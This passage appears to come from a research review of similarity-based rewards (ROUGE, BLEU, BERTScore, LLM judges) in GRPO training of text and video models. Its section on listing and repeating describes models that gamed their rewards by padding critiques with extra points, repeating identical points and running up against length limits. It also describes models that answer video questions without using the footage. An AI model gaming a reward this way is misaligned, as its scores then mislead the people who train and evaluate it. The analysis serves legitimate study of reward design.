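A rise of 0.05 may be larger than it looks, because ROUGE-L varies little on paragraph-length answers. On the Reddit questions that Krishna and colleagues used, the longest human answer scored only 0.05 higher than a random answer to a different question. BERTScores also tend to fall in a narrow range, so a rise of 0.25 is substantial. The models' answers may have come to resemble the references about as closely as they could, without getting better.

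A weak signal still changes a model, because GRPO turns even tiny gaps between rewards into full-sized updates, which can move the model in directions that have little to do with quality. Li and colleagues would have needed a run with random rewards to find out how much of the decline came from ROUGE-L and how much from training on any noisy reward.

### A pretrained model trained on BLEU

Chang and colleagues included such a run. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 3 billion parameters that had not been instruction-tuned, and Llama-3.1-8B, which they first gave a round of imitation training because it could barely handle chat prompts. They took 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU. GPT-4.1-mini graded the trained models on four instruction-following benchmarks, and the table gives the averages.

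| Training | Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

In the random-reward run, each answer received a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so any gains would come from the training procedure and not from the score. Such gains were plausible because earlier work had found that random rewards improve mathematical reasoning in some Qwen models, apparently by bringing out strategies that the models already had. On these benchmarks, the random reward barely changed the 7B model and lowered the 3B model by 4.3 points. BLEU therefore beat a random reward by 9.3 points on one model and 8.0 on the other,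 which is good evidence that the models learned something from the score itself. The 3B result also shows that noise alone can make a model worse, so the declines in Li and colleagues' experiment need not mean that ROUGE-L and BERTScore consistently give bad answers higher scores.

One pass over the prompts takes 1,250 steps with GRPO and far fewer with imitation, because GRPO works through eight answers per prompt. When the researchers gave imitation the same number of steps, it overtook BLEU on both Qwen models and nearly tied with it on Llama. They note that no comparison is strictly fair, because the two methods optimise the model differently. Still, the benchmark results give little reason to choose BLEU over imitating the references for longer.

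### What the BLEU-trained model wrote

The clearest change was that the model began to answer the question. One prompt asked for headlines about a discovery in bio-energy. The starting model wrote about counting fruit in two baskets, with Python code and a few stray Korean characters. After training on BLEU, it wrote four headlines on the right topic. Answers this different are easy to distinguish by their BLEU scores.

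Chang and colleagues also measured factual accuracy with VeriScore, a tool that splits an answer into claims and checks each against web search results. Its score combines the share of claims those results support with a measure of whether the answer makes enough supported claims.

| Questions | Imitation | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
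| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

BLEU did best on two of the three sets, but these scores do not measure whether an answer is correct. One question asked for the age of the world's oldest verified living person. The BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka, wrongly stated that she was alive in October 2023, and gave a birth date that VeriScore rejected. VeriScore rejected only three of the answer's 19 claims because it also counted safe statements, such as that she had lived through both world wars. It listed one claim twice, that she had lived through the Great Depression, and accepted it once and rejected it once.

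The BLEU-trained Qwen models also learned to open with "Certainly!", which began 51.6% (3B) and 27.1% (7B) of their answers but appears in fewer than 1% of the references. With the reward model, the most common opener was "Sure!". Llama did neither, and the researchers suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency from Qwen's pretraining. GRPO can do this because it reinforces whatever opener a successful answer happens to have. In the sample answers in Li and colleagues' paper, their PrefBERT-trained Qwen model also starts with "Certainly!", which fits this explanation.

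To check for reward hacking, Chang and colleagues had two annotators compare answers from the BLEU-trained 7B model and the one trained on the reward model. They used 120 prompts, hid the models' names and removed the answers' openers. One annotator judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other annotator did so in 52.5%. Because ties count in BLEU's favour, two equally good models would score above 50%.

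By the published numbers, the BLEU-trained answer lost 96 of 240 judgements. Both annotators had a clear preference on only 63 prompts, so at least 57 judgements were ties and at most 87 were wins. The result is close to even, and the reward model's small lead could be chance. The annotators were co-authors, although they had not set up the task or seen any outputs beforehand. They agreed with each other only moderately. The comparison leaves out the starting model and the imitation-trained one, so human judgement has not confirmed the benchmark gains.

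### Similarity as one reward among several

Some researchers use similarity only to score the part of an answer that a program can't check. Pappone and colleagues trained a model on questions from Italian medical school entrance exams. One reward checked the chosen option, two checked the format and whether the answer included written reasoning, and a fourth compared the explanation with one written by a tutor. The researchers varied only the fourth. Three language models then compared the explanations in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

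| Model | Elo |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 1554 |
| Embedding similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542 |
| ROUGE-L | 1507 |
| Further pretraining only | 1504 |
| Further pretraining and imitation | 1485 |
| LLM judge as reward | 1481 |
| Baseline | 1467 |

The model trained with the embedding reward scored 47 points above the one trained with ROUGE-L, which corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons, and 88 points above the baseline, which corresponds to about 62%. Reinforcement learning started from a model that had already gone through further pretraining and imitation, so that model's score of 1485 is probably a better point of comparison than the baseline. Training with ROUGE-L raised that score by about 22 points, to the level of the model that had only the further pretraining.

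The embedding and ROUGE-L models chose the right option equally often, about 58% of the time, so the difference between them lies in the explanations. Part of that difference may come from how the rewards were scaled. The researchers stretched the embedding score to cover most of the range from 0 to 1, then added the four rewards without weights. If ROUGE-L varied less, it had less influence on the total. They also did not train a model without an explanation reward, and no people rated the results.

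In *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about Thai law and cite the relevant sections. Every run rewarded format and correct citations. To reward the answer itself, they used either its embedding similarity to the reference or the verdict of a 72-billion-parameter judge, which graded how much of the reference the answer covered and whether it contradicted the reference. They also included a run with no answer reward. GPT-4o graded the finished models on coverage and consistency, where consistency means not contradicting the reference. The table gives the results for OpenThaiGPT1.5, the model on which they tried every combination.

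| Answer reward | Coverage, commercial law | Consistency, commercial law | Coverage, tax | Consistency, tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| None (citations only) | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| LLM judge | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

On commercial law, the embedding reward raised coverage by 0.17 over the run with citation rewards only. This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that a similarity reward improved an already tuned model. The embedding reward also cost less than the judge, at about $85 of computing compared with $216.

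On commercial law, the embedding reward produced higher coverage but lower consistency than the judge for all three models. For Qwen2.5, consistency fell from 0.84 before training to 0.82. This pattern is expected, because embeddings capture whether an answer discusses the right points more reliably than they capture contradictions.

The researchers also compared similarity scores with GPT-4o's grades. On commercial law, answers with higher similarity tended to have better coverage and consistency. On tax questions, which often require combining several laws, they found almost no relation. This suggests that training on tax questions with this reward would work poorly. It doesn't explain the models' weak results on tax, because all the training questions came from commercial law. The tax results are also noisy. One model's drop in coverage, from 0.34 to 0.25, is about twice the variation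 between repeated runs, and the other two models show no comparable fall.

### Listing and repeating to raise the score

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases of reward hacking in detail. The researchers trained models to compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. Part of the reward measured how closely the critique resembled a human one. A language model extracted and matched the points in both critiques, and the researchers computed precision, recall and F1 from the matching points instead of matching words.

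When the researchers trained a model on recall, it learned to list too many critiques, because adding another point never lowers recall. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. Recall had done well on 49 critiques that the researchers labelled by hand, identifying sound critiques at least as accurately as F1 in every setting. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scorer and all points included, recall was right 93.9% of the time and F1 85.7%. That test could not reveal the weakness because no model had written the 49 critiques to raise recall.

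The researchers switched to F1, which penalises unmatched points. In long training runs, the model then began to repeat identical critiques. Its answers became very long and its similarity reward kept rising, while it chose the better answer less often. Repetition could raise the reward if the scorer counted every copy of a matching point. Suppose the human critique makes two points and the model makes three, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40. If the model repeats the matching point three more times, precision rises to 4/6 and F1 to 0.57. The researchers gave the similarity reward only when F1 exceeded 0.5, so in this example repetition alone would have earned it. To counter the repetition, they told the scorer to check for repeated arguments first.

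ROUGE blocks this trick because it caps how many times a word can match, but BERTScore has no such cap. Reward models that work without a reference can be easier to exploit through length. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on such a reward was reaching the 1,024-token limit by step 60. Answers from the similarity-trained models went from 194 words to about 180, close to the reference answers' average of 185.

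### Why the two main experiments disagree

The choice of score does not explain why similarity rewards helped in one experiment and seemed to do harm in the other. Training on BERTScore lowered GPT-4's ratings of both of Li and colleagues' models. Yet Chang and colleagues' 7B model reached 44.2 when trained on BERTScore with five references, almost as high as with BLEU. The experiments differ in several other ways.

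| | Li and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Instruction-tuned, 1.5B and 3B | Pretrained, 3B and 7B; 8B after imitation |
| References | Reddit replies, an older model's answers, existing documents | About half by people, half by models such as ChatGPT |
| Prompts | About 29,500, sampled from three data sets | 5,000 on which the start had the lowest BLEU |
| Longest answer in training | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |

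The starting model may explain the difference in results. On Chang and colleagues' benchmarks, training with BLEU raised the pretrained 3B model's score from 30.1 to 33.8, while the developer's tuned version scores 39.6. Li and colleagues started from that tuned version, so their model was already better than anything BLEU produced at that size. A reward that can teach a model to give answers instead of irrelevant text may not be good enough to improve a model that already answers competently.

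The direct tests of this idea are incomplete. Chang and colleagues found that the Qwen models did worse when a round of imitation came before GRPO than when they started GRPO directly, but they give no figures and don't state whether GRPO made the models worse than they had been after imitation. Their Llama model started from imitation, and training on BLEU still raised its score by 3.1 points, slightly more than training on the reward model did. The Thai and Italian models had also been tuned beforehand and still improved, although their training included other rewards to keep the answers correct. A tuned start therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

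The references may matter as much. Training models to imitate the references made them far worse in Li and colleagues' experiment and better in Chang and colleagues'. In both experiments, the similarity rewards moved GPT-based ratings in the same direction as imitation. These results are consistent with the reward pulling a model towards the quality of its references, so that a model weaker than its references would improve and a stronger one would get worse. Testing this would require training one tuned model on two sets of references for the same prompts, which neither group did.

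Chang and colleagues varied the references and the choice of prompts separately for their pretrained 7B model. Each run used 1,000 prompts. The starting model scored 34.3.

| Prompts | References | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest initial BLEU | Original | 33.4 |
| Medium initial BLEU | Original | 38.8 |
| Random | Original | 40.7 |
| Lowest initial BLEU | Original | 45.3 |
| Lowest initial BLEU | o4-mini | 42.9 |
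| Lowest initial BLEU | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Lowest initial BLEU | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 |
| Lowest initial BLEU | DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Lowest initial BLEU | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Prompt selection made a difference of nearly 12 points. BLEU training achieved nothing when the model's answers already resembled the references, and the same may happen with a tuned model. Random prompts still brought a gain of 6.4 points, so the lack of prompt selection in Li and colleagues' experiment can explain a smaller gain but not a decline.

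The strength of the model that wrote the references mattered little. References from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, worked almost as well as Claude's. Gemini was one of the strongest models used, but its references left the trained model performing only about as well as before. Length may explain this. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the trained model could write no more than 512 in training. BLEU's brevity penalty would multiply the score of a 300-token answer by 0.29 and that of a 512-token answer by 0.73, so the reward strongly favoured answers that ran up to the limit, even if they broke off before the end. Neither group trained models with answer length held fixed, so this explanation is untested.

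## How video systems use similarity rewards

Li's and Chang's groups trained on text questions. Developers of video models adopted ROUGE at about the same time, usually as one of several rewards, because the answers in their training data include letters, numbers and sentences.

### One reward for each kind of answer

Feng and colleagues built Video-R1, a model with 7 billion parameters, on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that takes text, images and video as input. They first trained it to imitate about 165,000 worked solutions from a larger model, then ran GRPO for 1,000 steps on questions from a pool of about 260,000. More than half of the questions in the pool are about still images, such as charts and geometry diagrams, because video questions that require reasoning were scarce. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer, and a program scores the answer using a rule for that type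 of answer.

| Type of answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Option letter | 1 for a match, otherwise 0 |
| Number | 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0 |
| Text read from an image | Based on the word error rate, which counts the edits needed to reach the reference |
| Estimated quantity | 1 minus the relative error |
| Free-form answer | Mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L |

GRPO compares only answers to the same question, so a ROUGE reward of 0.4 is never compared with the full reward for a correct multiple-choice letter. ROUGE is harder to combine with two bonuses that Feng and colleagues give only for correct answers. One bonus of 0.3 is related to the order of the frames, and another of 0.2 is for responses of 320 to 512 tokens. Because a ROUGE score doesn't classify an answer as right or wrong, they suggest counting a free-form answer as correct if it scores above a cut-off, such as 0.5.

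The table applies that cut-off to the four answers scored earlier against "the man puts the red cup on the table". The second-to-last column assumes that the group qualifies for the frame-order bonus, and the last column also assumes that all four answers are of the favoured length.

| Answer | Mean ROUGE | Correct at 0.5? | Advantage without bonuses | With frame-order bonus | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
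| "the man takes the red cup off the table" (false) | 0.69 | Yes | +1.31 | +1.54 | +1.60 |
| "he sets the crimson mug down on the desk" (paraphrase) | 0.26 | No | −0.36 | −0.46 | −0.49 |
| "on the table" (true but incomplete) | 0.47 | No | +0.45 | +0.10 | −0.03 |
| "he drinks from it" (false) | 0 | No | −1.40 | −1.19 | −1.09 |

Only the false answer, in which the cup leaves the table, passes the cut-off. The bonuses increase its advantage and remove that of the true fragment. Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because any value low enough for the paraphrase to pass also lets the false answer pass.

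### Ordered and shuffled frames

Feng and colleagues introduced the frame-order bonus because a video model can often answer from a single frame and ignore how events unfold. For each video question, the model produces eight answers with the frames in order and four with the frames shuffled. If *p* is the share of correct answers in the ordered group and $\tilde{p}$ the share in the shuffled group, then the bonus is

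$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0.3 & \text{if } p \ge \tilde{p} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every correct answer in the ordered group receives it. The shuffled answers serve only for comparison.

According to the paper's text, the ordered share must exceed the shuffled one, but the formula also gives the bonus for a tie, which makes the test rather easy to pass by luck. With eight ordered and four shuffled answers per question, a model that ignores frame order and is right half the time would qualify for the bonus on 58% of questions. A model that is right 90% of the time would qualify on 62%. Excluding ties would lower these figures to 42% and 29%.

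The frame-order bonus also has less effect on multiple-choice questions than expected from its size. If four of the eight ordered answers are correct, rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of +1 and −1. Rewards of 1.3 and 0 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. The bonus changes the advantages only if the group contains at least three different rewards. The length bonus can add a third reward, but the effect is small. If two of the four correct answers have the favoured length, the frame-order bonus lowers the advantage of those two from +1.17 to +1.14.

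Going by the published formulas, the bonus matters most for rewards that vary continuously, including those for free-form answers, where the label "correct" is least reliable. The red-cup question is the sort the bonus is meant for, because putting a cup down and picking it up can show much the same frames in opposite orders. Suppose the model writes the correct paraphrase whenever the frames are in order and guesses "the man takes the red cup off the table" whenever they are shuffled. At a cut-off of 0.5, the paraphrase counts as wrong and the guess as correct, so *p* is 0, $\tilde{p}$ is 1, and the model gets no bonus even though it used frame order perfectly.

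Even so, removing the bonus lowered the average over six benchmarks from 56.9 to 55.0, with a drop on every benchmark. A larger model judged that 75.0% of responses to time-related questions contained temporal reasoning with the bonus, compared with 60.2% without it. If the bonus mostly cancels on multiple-choice questions, the source of this improvement is unclear, though free-form and other continuously scored answers may account for some of it. The paper gives one result per version, so part of the benchmark difference may be variation between training runs.

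### A gate that one shared word opens

In *VIDEORFT*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model on a similar mix of answer types. Before reinforcement learning, they started with 310,000 questions with machine-written solutions and kept about 102,000 for the model to imitate. For open-ended questions, they discarded solutions whose final answer had a low embedding similarity to the reference. During reinforcement learning, they scored free-form answers with ROUGE and added a bonus for reasoning that fits the footage.

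To compute the bonus, a program finds the first full stop in the model's reasoning and takes a fixed number of tokens after it. The researchers had noticed that models usually begin by restating the question and then describe the video. SigLIP, a network that produces comparable embeddings for text and images, turns this passage into a vector *t*. It also embeds a sample of frames, and the program averages the frame vectors into a single vector *v*. The bonus and the total reward are

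$$R_s = \min\big(1,\; 2\max(\cos(t, v),\, 0)\big), \qquad R = R_f + R_a + \mathbb{1}[R_a > 0]\, R_s$$

where $R_f$ rewards the correct format and $R_a$ is the accuracy reward. The average of the frame vectors is the same in any order. The bonus can therefore favour a description that mentions a man, a cup and a table, but it compares the text with the same vector whether the cup is going down or coming up.

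The last term allows the bonus only if the accuracy reward is above zero. Wang and colleagues added it to avoid reinforcing a plausible description that leads to a wrong answer. This works for multiple-choice questions, because a wrong letter has an accuracy reward of zero. For a free-form answer, $R_a$ is a ROUGE score, and both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are above zero if the answer shares even one word with the reference, so a wrong answer can still receive the bonus.

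"He drinks from it" shares no word with the red-cup reference, so it gets no bonus. "He drinks from the mug" is just as wrong but shares the word "the". The answer has five words and the reference has nine, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 2/14, or 0.14, and ROUGE-2 is zero. If the program averages the three scores, as in Video-R1, the accuracy reward is 0.10. If the description has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the footage, the bonus adds 0.6. The wrong answer therefore receives 0.70 before the format reward, and 86% of that comes from the bonus.

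One such word can also change whether training encourages or discourages another answer. Suppose each of the four red-cup answers has a description that would earn a bonus of 0.6. "He drinks from it" doesn't get the bonus, which lowers the group's average enough to give the correct paraphrase an advantage of +0.12. If that answer is instead "he drinks from the mug", all four answers get the bonus, so it cancels out and the paraphrase's advantage falls to −0.52.

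The gate can also exclude correct answers. "Soccer" scores zero against "association football", so it receives neither the ROUGE reward nor the bonus. A higher threshold would stop answers from passing the gate just because they share a few function words with the reference, but it would also exclude more paraphrases.

Wang and colleagues tested the bonus with and without the gate:

| Reward | VSI-Bench | VideoMMMU | MMVU | MVBench | TempCompass | VideoMME | Mean |
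|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and accuracy | 33.2 | 49.1 | 66.4 | 61.1 | 72.4 | 58.5 | 56.8 |
| Bonus without gate | 34.6 | 50.2 | 65.2 | 61.4 | 73.9 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Bonus with gate | 36.8 | 51.1 | 68.5 | 62.1 | 73.7 | 59.8 | 58.7 |

The paper describes the ungated bonus as a consistent improvement, but it lowered two of the six results and left the mean almost unchanged. The gated bonus raised the mean by 1.9 points compared with no bonus. Changing the factor of 2 in the bonus formula to 1, 3 or 4 lowered the mean by only 0.6 to 0.9 points, so the gain from the gate is probably more than noise. It most likely comes from questions with right-or-wrong rewards, where the gate works as intended. For free-form answers, the gate makes almost no difference, because few wrong English sentences share no words with a full-sentence reference.

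### An agent trained mostly on free-form questions

Video-R1 and VideoRFT receive a fixed sample of frames. EVA, the video agent of Zhang and colleagues, starts with only the question and some basic facts about the video, such as its length. It requests frames by giving a start time, an end time, a number of frames and a resolution. After looking at them, it either requests more or answers. The researchers trained it first by imitation and then with KTO, on examples labelled as good or bad strategies. The last stage was GRPO on about 9,600 open-ended questions and 1,100 multiple-choice ones. Partway through this stage, they collected questions the model got wrong and had a larger model use them as examples to write new open-ended questions about other videos.

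EVA's training favours open-ended questions partly because multiple-choice options invite guessing, and the model still produced plausible guesses from too few frames after the KTO stage. The reward also discourages guessing in other ways. A correct multiple-choice answer earns 1 only if the base model also answers correctly from the frames EVA retrieved last. A wrong answer after using the tool earns 0.05, well below the 0.20 to 0.25 that a blind guess earns on average.

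For open-ended answers, ROUGE compares only the answer with the reference text and does not check either against the frames, so a guess can score well by reusing words from the question. Asked "What does the man do with the red cup?", a model without access to the video might answer "the man drinks from the red cup". This shares five words and three word pairs with the reference, "the man puts the red cup on the table", so its mean ROUGE is 0.56. That is more than twice the score for blind guessing on a multiple-choice question or for the correct paraphrase.

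A short reference largely removes this credit. The same guess scores only 0.13 against "on the table" because the two share only the word "the". The short answers in EVA's training data probably helped a good deal. The credit also cancels within a group if all eight answers repeat the question's wording, but not if only some do.

### Free-form training, multiple-choice tests

These systems improved on standard video benchmarks after reinforcement learning. With 16 frames, Video-R1's average over six benchmarks rose from 53.7 after imitation training to 56.9. But the benchmarks consist mainly of multiple-choice questions, with some that require numerical answers. Feng and colleagues used only the multiple-choice part of MMVU, a test of specialist knowledge, "for stability and consistency". Wang and colleagues did the same.

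These multiple-choice tests require only a one-letter answer, so a model can do well on them even if training has taught it to echo the question, pad its answers or copy the style of the references. The tests could detect a reward that made the model worse at recognising what happens in a video, but only if it also made the model worse at choosing among the options.

VideoRFT's reported gains also need careful interpretation. The paper reports gains over its base model of 5.0 points on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, and 7.0 on VideoMME, a general video test. But its base-model scores are identical to those Feng and colleagues report for the same model after imitation training, tested on 16 frames, while Wang and colleagues tested VideoRFT on 32. Compared with Feng and colleagues' 32-frame results for the base model without imitation training, the gains would be 6.7 and 3.2 points.

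EVA provides the best indirect evidence for ROUGE, because ROUGE was used to score answers to about nine-tenths of the questions in EVA's last stage of training. The table shows accuracy before and after that stage. Zhang and colleagues give different final figures in their results table and in their discussion of it.

| Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO, results table | After GRPO, discussion |
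|---|---|---|---|
| LongVideoBench | 53.2 | 55.0 | 55.1 |
| MLVU | 57.4 | 68.3 | 60.5 |
| VideoMME | 56.5 | 60.2 | 59.9 |
| LVBench | 36.0 | 43.3 | 38.1 |
| Video-Holmes | 32.9 | 37.2 | 36.7 |

Accuracy rose on every benchmark in both sets of figures, although the gain on MLVU is 10.9 points in one and 3.1 in the other. The agent improved at multiple-choice questions while training on a reward that mostly scored sentences, possibly because it was learning where to look in the video. An agent that finds the right moment is more likely to name the right object, and when the reference answer is short, that word makes up a large share of the ROUGE score, so even a rough score could be enough to teach this skill.

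It is unclear how much of the gain comes from ROUGE. The multiple-choice questions had a stricter reward and may have contributed disproportionately to their number. Zhang and colleagues trained versions on multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and a mixture of both, and the mixture did best on VideoMME. This supports using both formats, but each format had its own scoring method, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from that of the scoring. A run with random rewards, like the one Chang and colleagues used for BLEU, would have been a useful baseline.

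The ablations of the other two systems don't isolate the effect of ROUGE either. Feng and colleagues removed the image data, the frame-order bonus, the imitation stage and the length bonus in turn. Wang and colleagues varied the training stages, the consistency bonus and its gate. All these versions kept ROUGE in the reward, so none used exact match, embedding similarity or a judge in its place.

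Zhang and colleagues included one test without multiple-choice questions, ELV-Halluc, which measures errors in how a model combines details from different moments. EVA's average accuracy was 26.2%, and the base model's was 18.1%. On the test's measure of these errors, where lower is better, EVA scored 5.0 and the base model 8.8. These results are encouraging, but they again measure accuracy, and they compare the complete agent with a base model that had none of the three training stages and no frame-selection tool.

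### PrefBERT and LLM judges

Some later systems score free-form answers in other ways.

| System | Option answers | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Video-RAISE | The model's confidence in its answer | PrefBERT, adjusted by confidence |
| FrameMind | Exact match | Judge (GPT-4o mini) |
| VideoBrain | Judge (Qwen-Flash), 0 or 1 | Judge (DeepSeek-V3.2), 0 to 1 |

Video-RAISE comes from *Let VLMs Grade Their Own Thoughts*, a 2026 paper at the computer vision conference CVPR. The researchers trained on Video-R1's data but replaced ROUGE-1 with PrefBERT, the small scoring network from Li and colleagues' experiment, to better capture the meaning of open-ended answers. That experiment used much longer answers than many video questions need, so PrefBERT may behave differently on video answers.

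The method then uses confidence to separate answers with almost equal scores. It groups answers whose scores fall within the same 0.01-wide interval and gives them the group's median score. Within each group, it adds a bonus to answers whose words the model assigns higher probability. The bonus is always smaller than the gap to the next group, so a confident answer can't overtake one in a higher group. For example, if two answers share a median of 0.60 and the next group's median is 0.80, the more confident answer rises to 0.66 and the other stays at 0.60.

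This fixes only some of the near-ties that cause problems in GRPO. The formula subtracts a fixed amount from the available bonus, so a group of two answers gets no bonus unless the next group scores at least 0.077 higher. If PrefBERT scores are as close as 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, the formula leaves them almost unchanged, and GRPO magnifies the differences as before.

With 16 frames, Video-RAISE averaged 58.8 on the same six benchmarks, compared with 56.9 for ordinary GRPO from the same starting model. The researchers again used only the multiple-choice part of MMVU. The 1.9-point gain also includes the effect of the confidence rewards. The supplement to *Let VLMs Grade Their Own Thoughts* varies the starting model, the source of the confidence scores and the KL penalty, but it doesn't compare PrefBERT with ROUGE.

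*FrameMind* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge open-ended answers. The system can request a single high-resolution frame or a short sequence, over at most three turns. A correct answer receives 1 point, and the judge's verdict also determines most of the reward for using these tools. With both tools and two turns, a correct answer receives 2.7 in total and a wrong one 0.74, so a correct paraphrase that the judge rejects loses 1.96 points, almost twice the nominal reward for a correct answer. But a good judge would reject "the man takes the red cup off the table", however many words it shares with the reference. FrameMind also subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so small differences between rewards stay small.

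VideoBrain, by Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), still rewards similarity but measures it with a language model. This judge compares a free-form answer with the reference and scores it from 0 to 1. It should treat "soccer" as equivalent to "association football" and detect when a single verb reverses the meaning. But it still scores agreement with the reference, so it can't check a detail that the reference leaves out, such as which hand the man used.

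Like EVA, VideoBrain can request more frames, and Zou and colleagues worried that it would always do so to collect rewards. They sorted the training questions by whether a smaller model could answer them from 16 initial frames. On questions the smaller model could answer, VideoBrain earns an extra 0.5 only if it answers correctly without requesting more frames. On questions that need more evidence, it earns 0.5 for a correct answer after a request and 0.2 for a wrong answer after a request. The full system scored 3.5 to 9.0 points above its baseline on four long-video benchmarks while using 30% to 40% fewer frames. That gain reflects the combined effect of the judge, the new tools and the rewards for using them sparingly.

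OpenREAD, a driving system, adds embedding similarity to a judge's score to keep answers short. The judge can assess correctness, while similarity to a brief reference discourages extra text. Too much weight on similarity would again favour answers that merely sound like the reference.

By August 2026, *TrustRoboReward*, a study of reward models for robots, was using a judge that receives the video. The judge grades each answer from 1 to 5 according to what is visible, and its instructions list invented objects and events as reasons for the lowest grade. Such a judge could reject "takes the red cup off the table" because the footage contradicts it, and could check which hand the man used even if no reference answer mentions it. As a GRPO reward, though, a five-point scale would often produce ties, and a group whose answers all get a 4 would provide no learning signal.

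## Whether the model sees and reasons as people do

A similarity reward compares one text with another, and a model can write the right text for the wrong reasons. The perception gap is the distance between what a model's answer or explanation claims to rest on and what people see and reason from in the same material. Suppose a man puts a red cup on a table at the start of a clip, and the question is what he does with it. The gap can open in three ways:

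- The model guesses. It answers "the man puts the red cup on the table" because cups often end up on tables, and it would have written the same about a black screen.
- The model gives the right answer but misreports the footage, for example by claiming that he puts the cup down at the end of the clip.
- The model makes a false observation in human wording. A person explained that "his hand is steady and the cup is full", and the model writes "his hand is steady and the cup is not full".

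A reward that scores only the final answer is unaffected by the wrong time and the false remark about the full cup. A reward that also scores the explanation by shared words can even reward the false remark, which has a ROUGE-1 recall of 1 because it contains all nine words of the human explanation.

### What follows from scoring text alone

A similarity reward has the form *f*(*y*, *y*\*), where *y* is the model's text and *y*\* is the reference. The formula doesn't include the video, so two models that write the same text get the same reward even if only one of them used the video. The same is true of exact matching on multiple-choice letters.

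It doesn't follow that training on such a reward makes a model ignore the video. A model that ignores it will usually be wrong more often and earn less on average. Let

$$D = \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{video used}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{video ignored}]$$

with both averages taken over many questions. If *D* is positive, training favours using the footage, although no single score reveals whether the model did.

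The sign of *D* depends on the questions, the references and the score. When the reference was "the man puts the red cup on the table", the blind guess "the man drinks from the red cup" had a mean ROUGE of 0.56, and the correct paraphrase "he sets the crimson mug down on the desk" had only 0.26. On this question, *D* is 0.44 if a model that watches the clip happens to use the reference's exact words, and −0.30 if it writes the paraphrase. A judge that gives both correct answers 1 and the blind guess 0 would make *D* equal to 1 in either case.

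The rest of the argument is inference. An explanation contains many statements, and one false word barely changes its overlap with a reference, so a model trained to resemble human explanations might come to make more false statements in human-like wording. This is plausible, but it would happen only if false explanations tend to overlap more with the reference than true ones do, or if the model drifts that way for some other reason, and we can't tell either from the formula. Video-R1's frame-order bonus and VideoRFT's consistency bonus make the reward depend on the footage, but they leave the ROUGE score itself unchanged.

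### Answers without the video

The simplest way to test whether a model is guessing is to remove the video. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models 1,721 free-form questions about short clips of household and everyday activities. The footage shows the answers to some questions, only clues to others, and nothing relevant to the rest. A language model graded the replies, and its judgements of their content agreed well with human labels.

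The ten models, which include the recent GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, clearly use the footage. On the questions that the footage answers, they were right 83.4% to 97.7% of the time with the video and 23.8% to 42.2% without it. The scores without the video are high for questions with no options to choose from. But on the 178 questions that every model got wrong without the video, the models still scored 75.3% to 97.2% with it.

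A correct blind answer shows that a model can guess the answer to a question, but not that it guessed when it had the video. Refusals reveal more about whether a model's claims depend on its evidence. The table gives, for three of the models, the share of questions each declined to answer when the prompt asked only for a brief answer based on the video.

| What the model received | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
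|---|---|---|---|
| A clip that doesn't contain the answer | 47.9% | 39.4% | 10.6% |
| The same questions with no video | 5.2% | 15.8% | 9.6% |
| A blank clip in place of one that contains the answer | 73.0% | 43.0% | 2.5% |
| An unrelated clip in place of one that contains the answer | 58.9% | 66.8% | 20.3% |

GPT-6.1 Terra and Qwen3-VL-8B can see video, but their answers depend only loosely on what it shows. GPT-6.1 Terra refused to answer far less often when it had no video than when it had a video that lacked the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "guitar" to one question whether it received the right clip, a blank clip, an unrelated clip or no clip.

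The results on questions with partial clues show this too. In one clip, a worker scrapes a patch of floor beside a finished area, and the question is what he will do next. The models reached the answer the clues supported on 76.8% of such questions with the video and 47.6% without it. With the video, they presented that answer as a guess on only 1.1% and nearly always stated it as fact.

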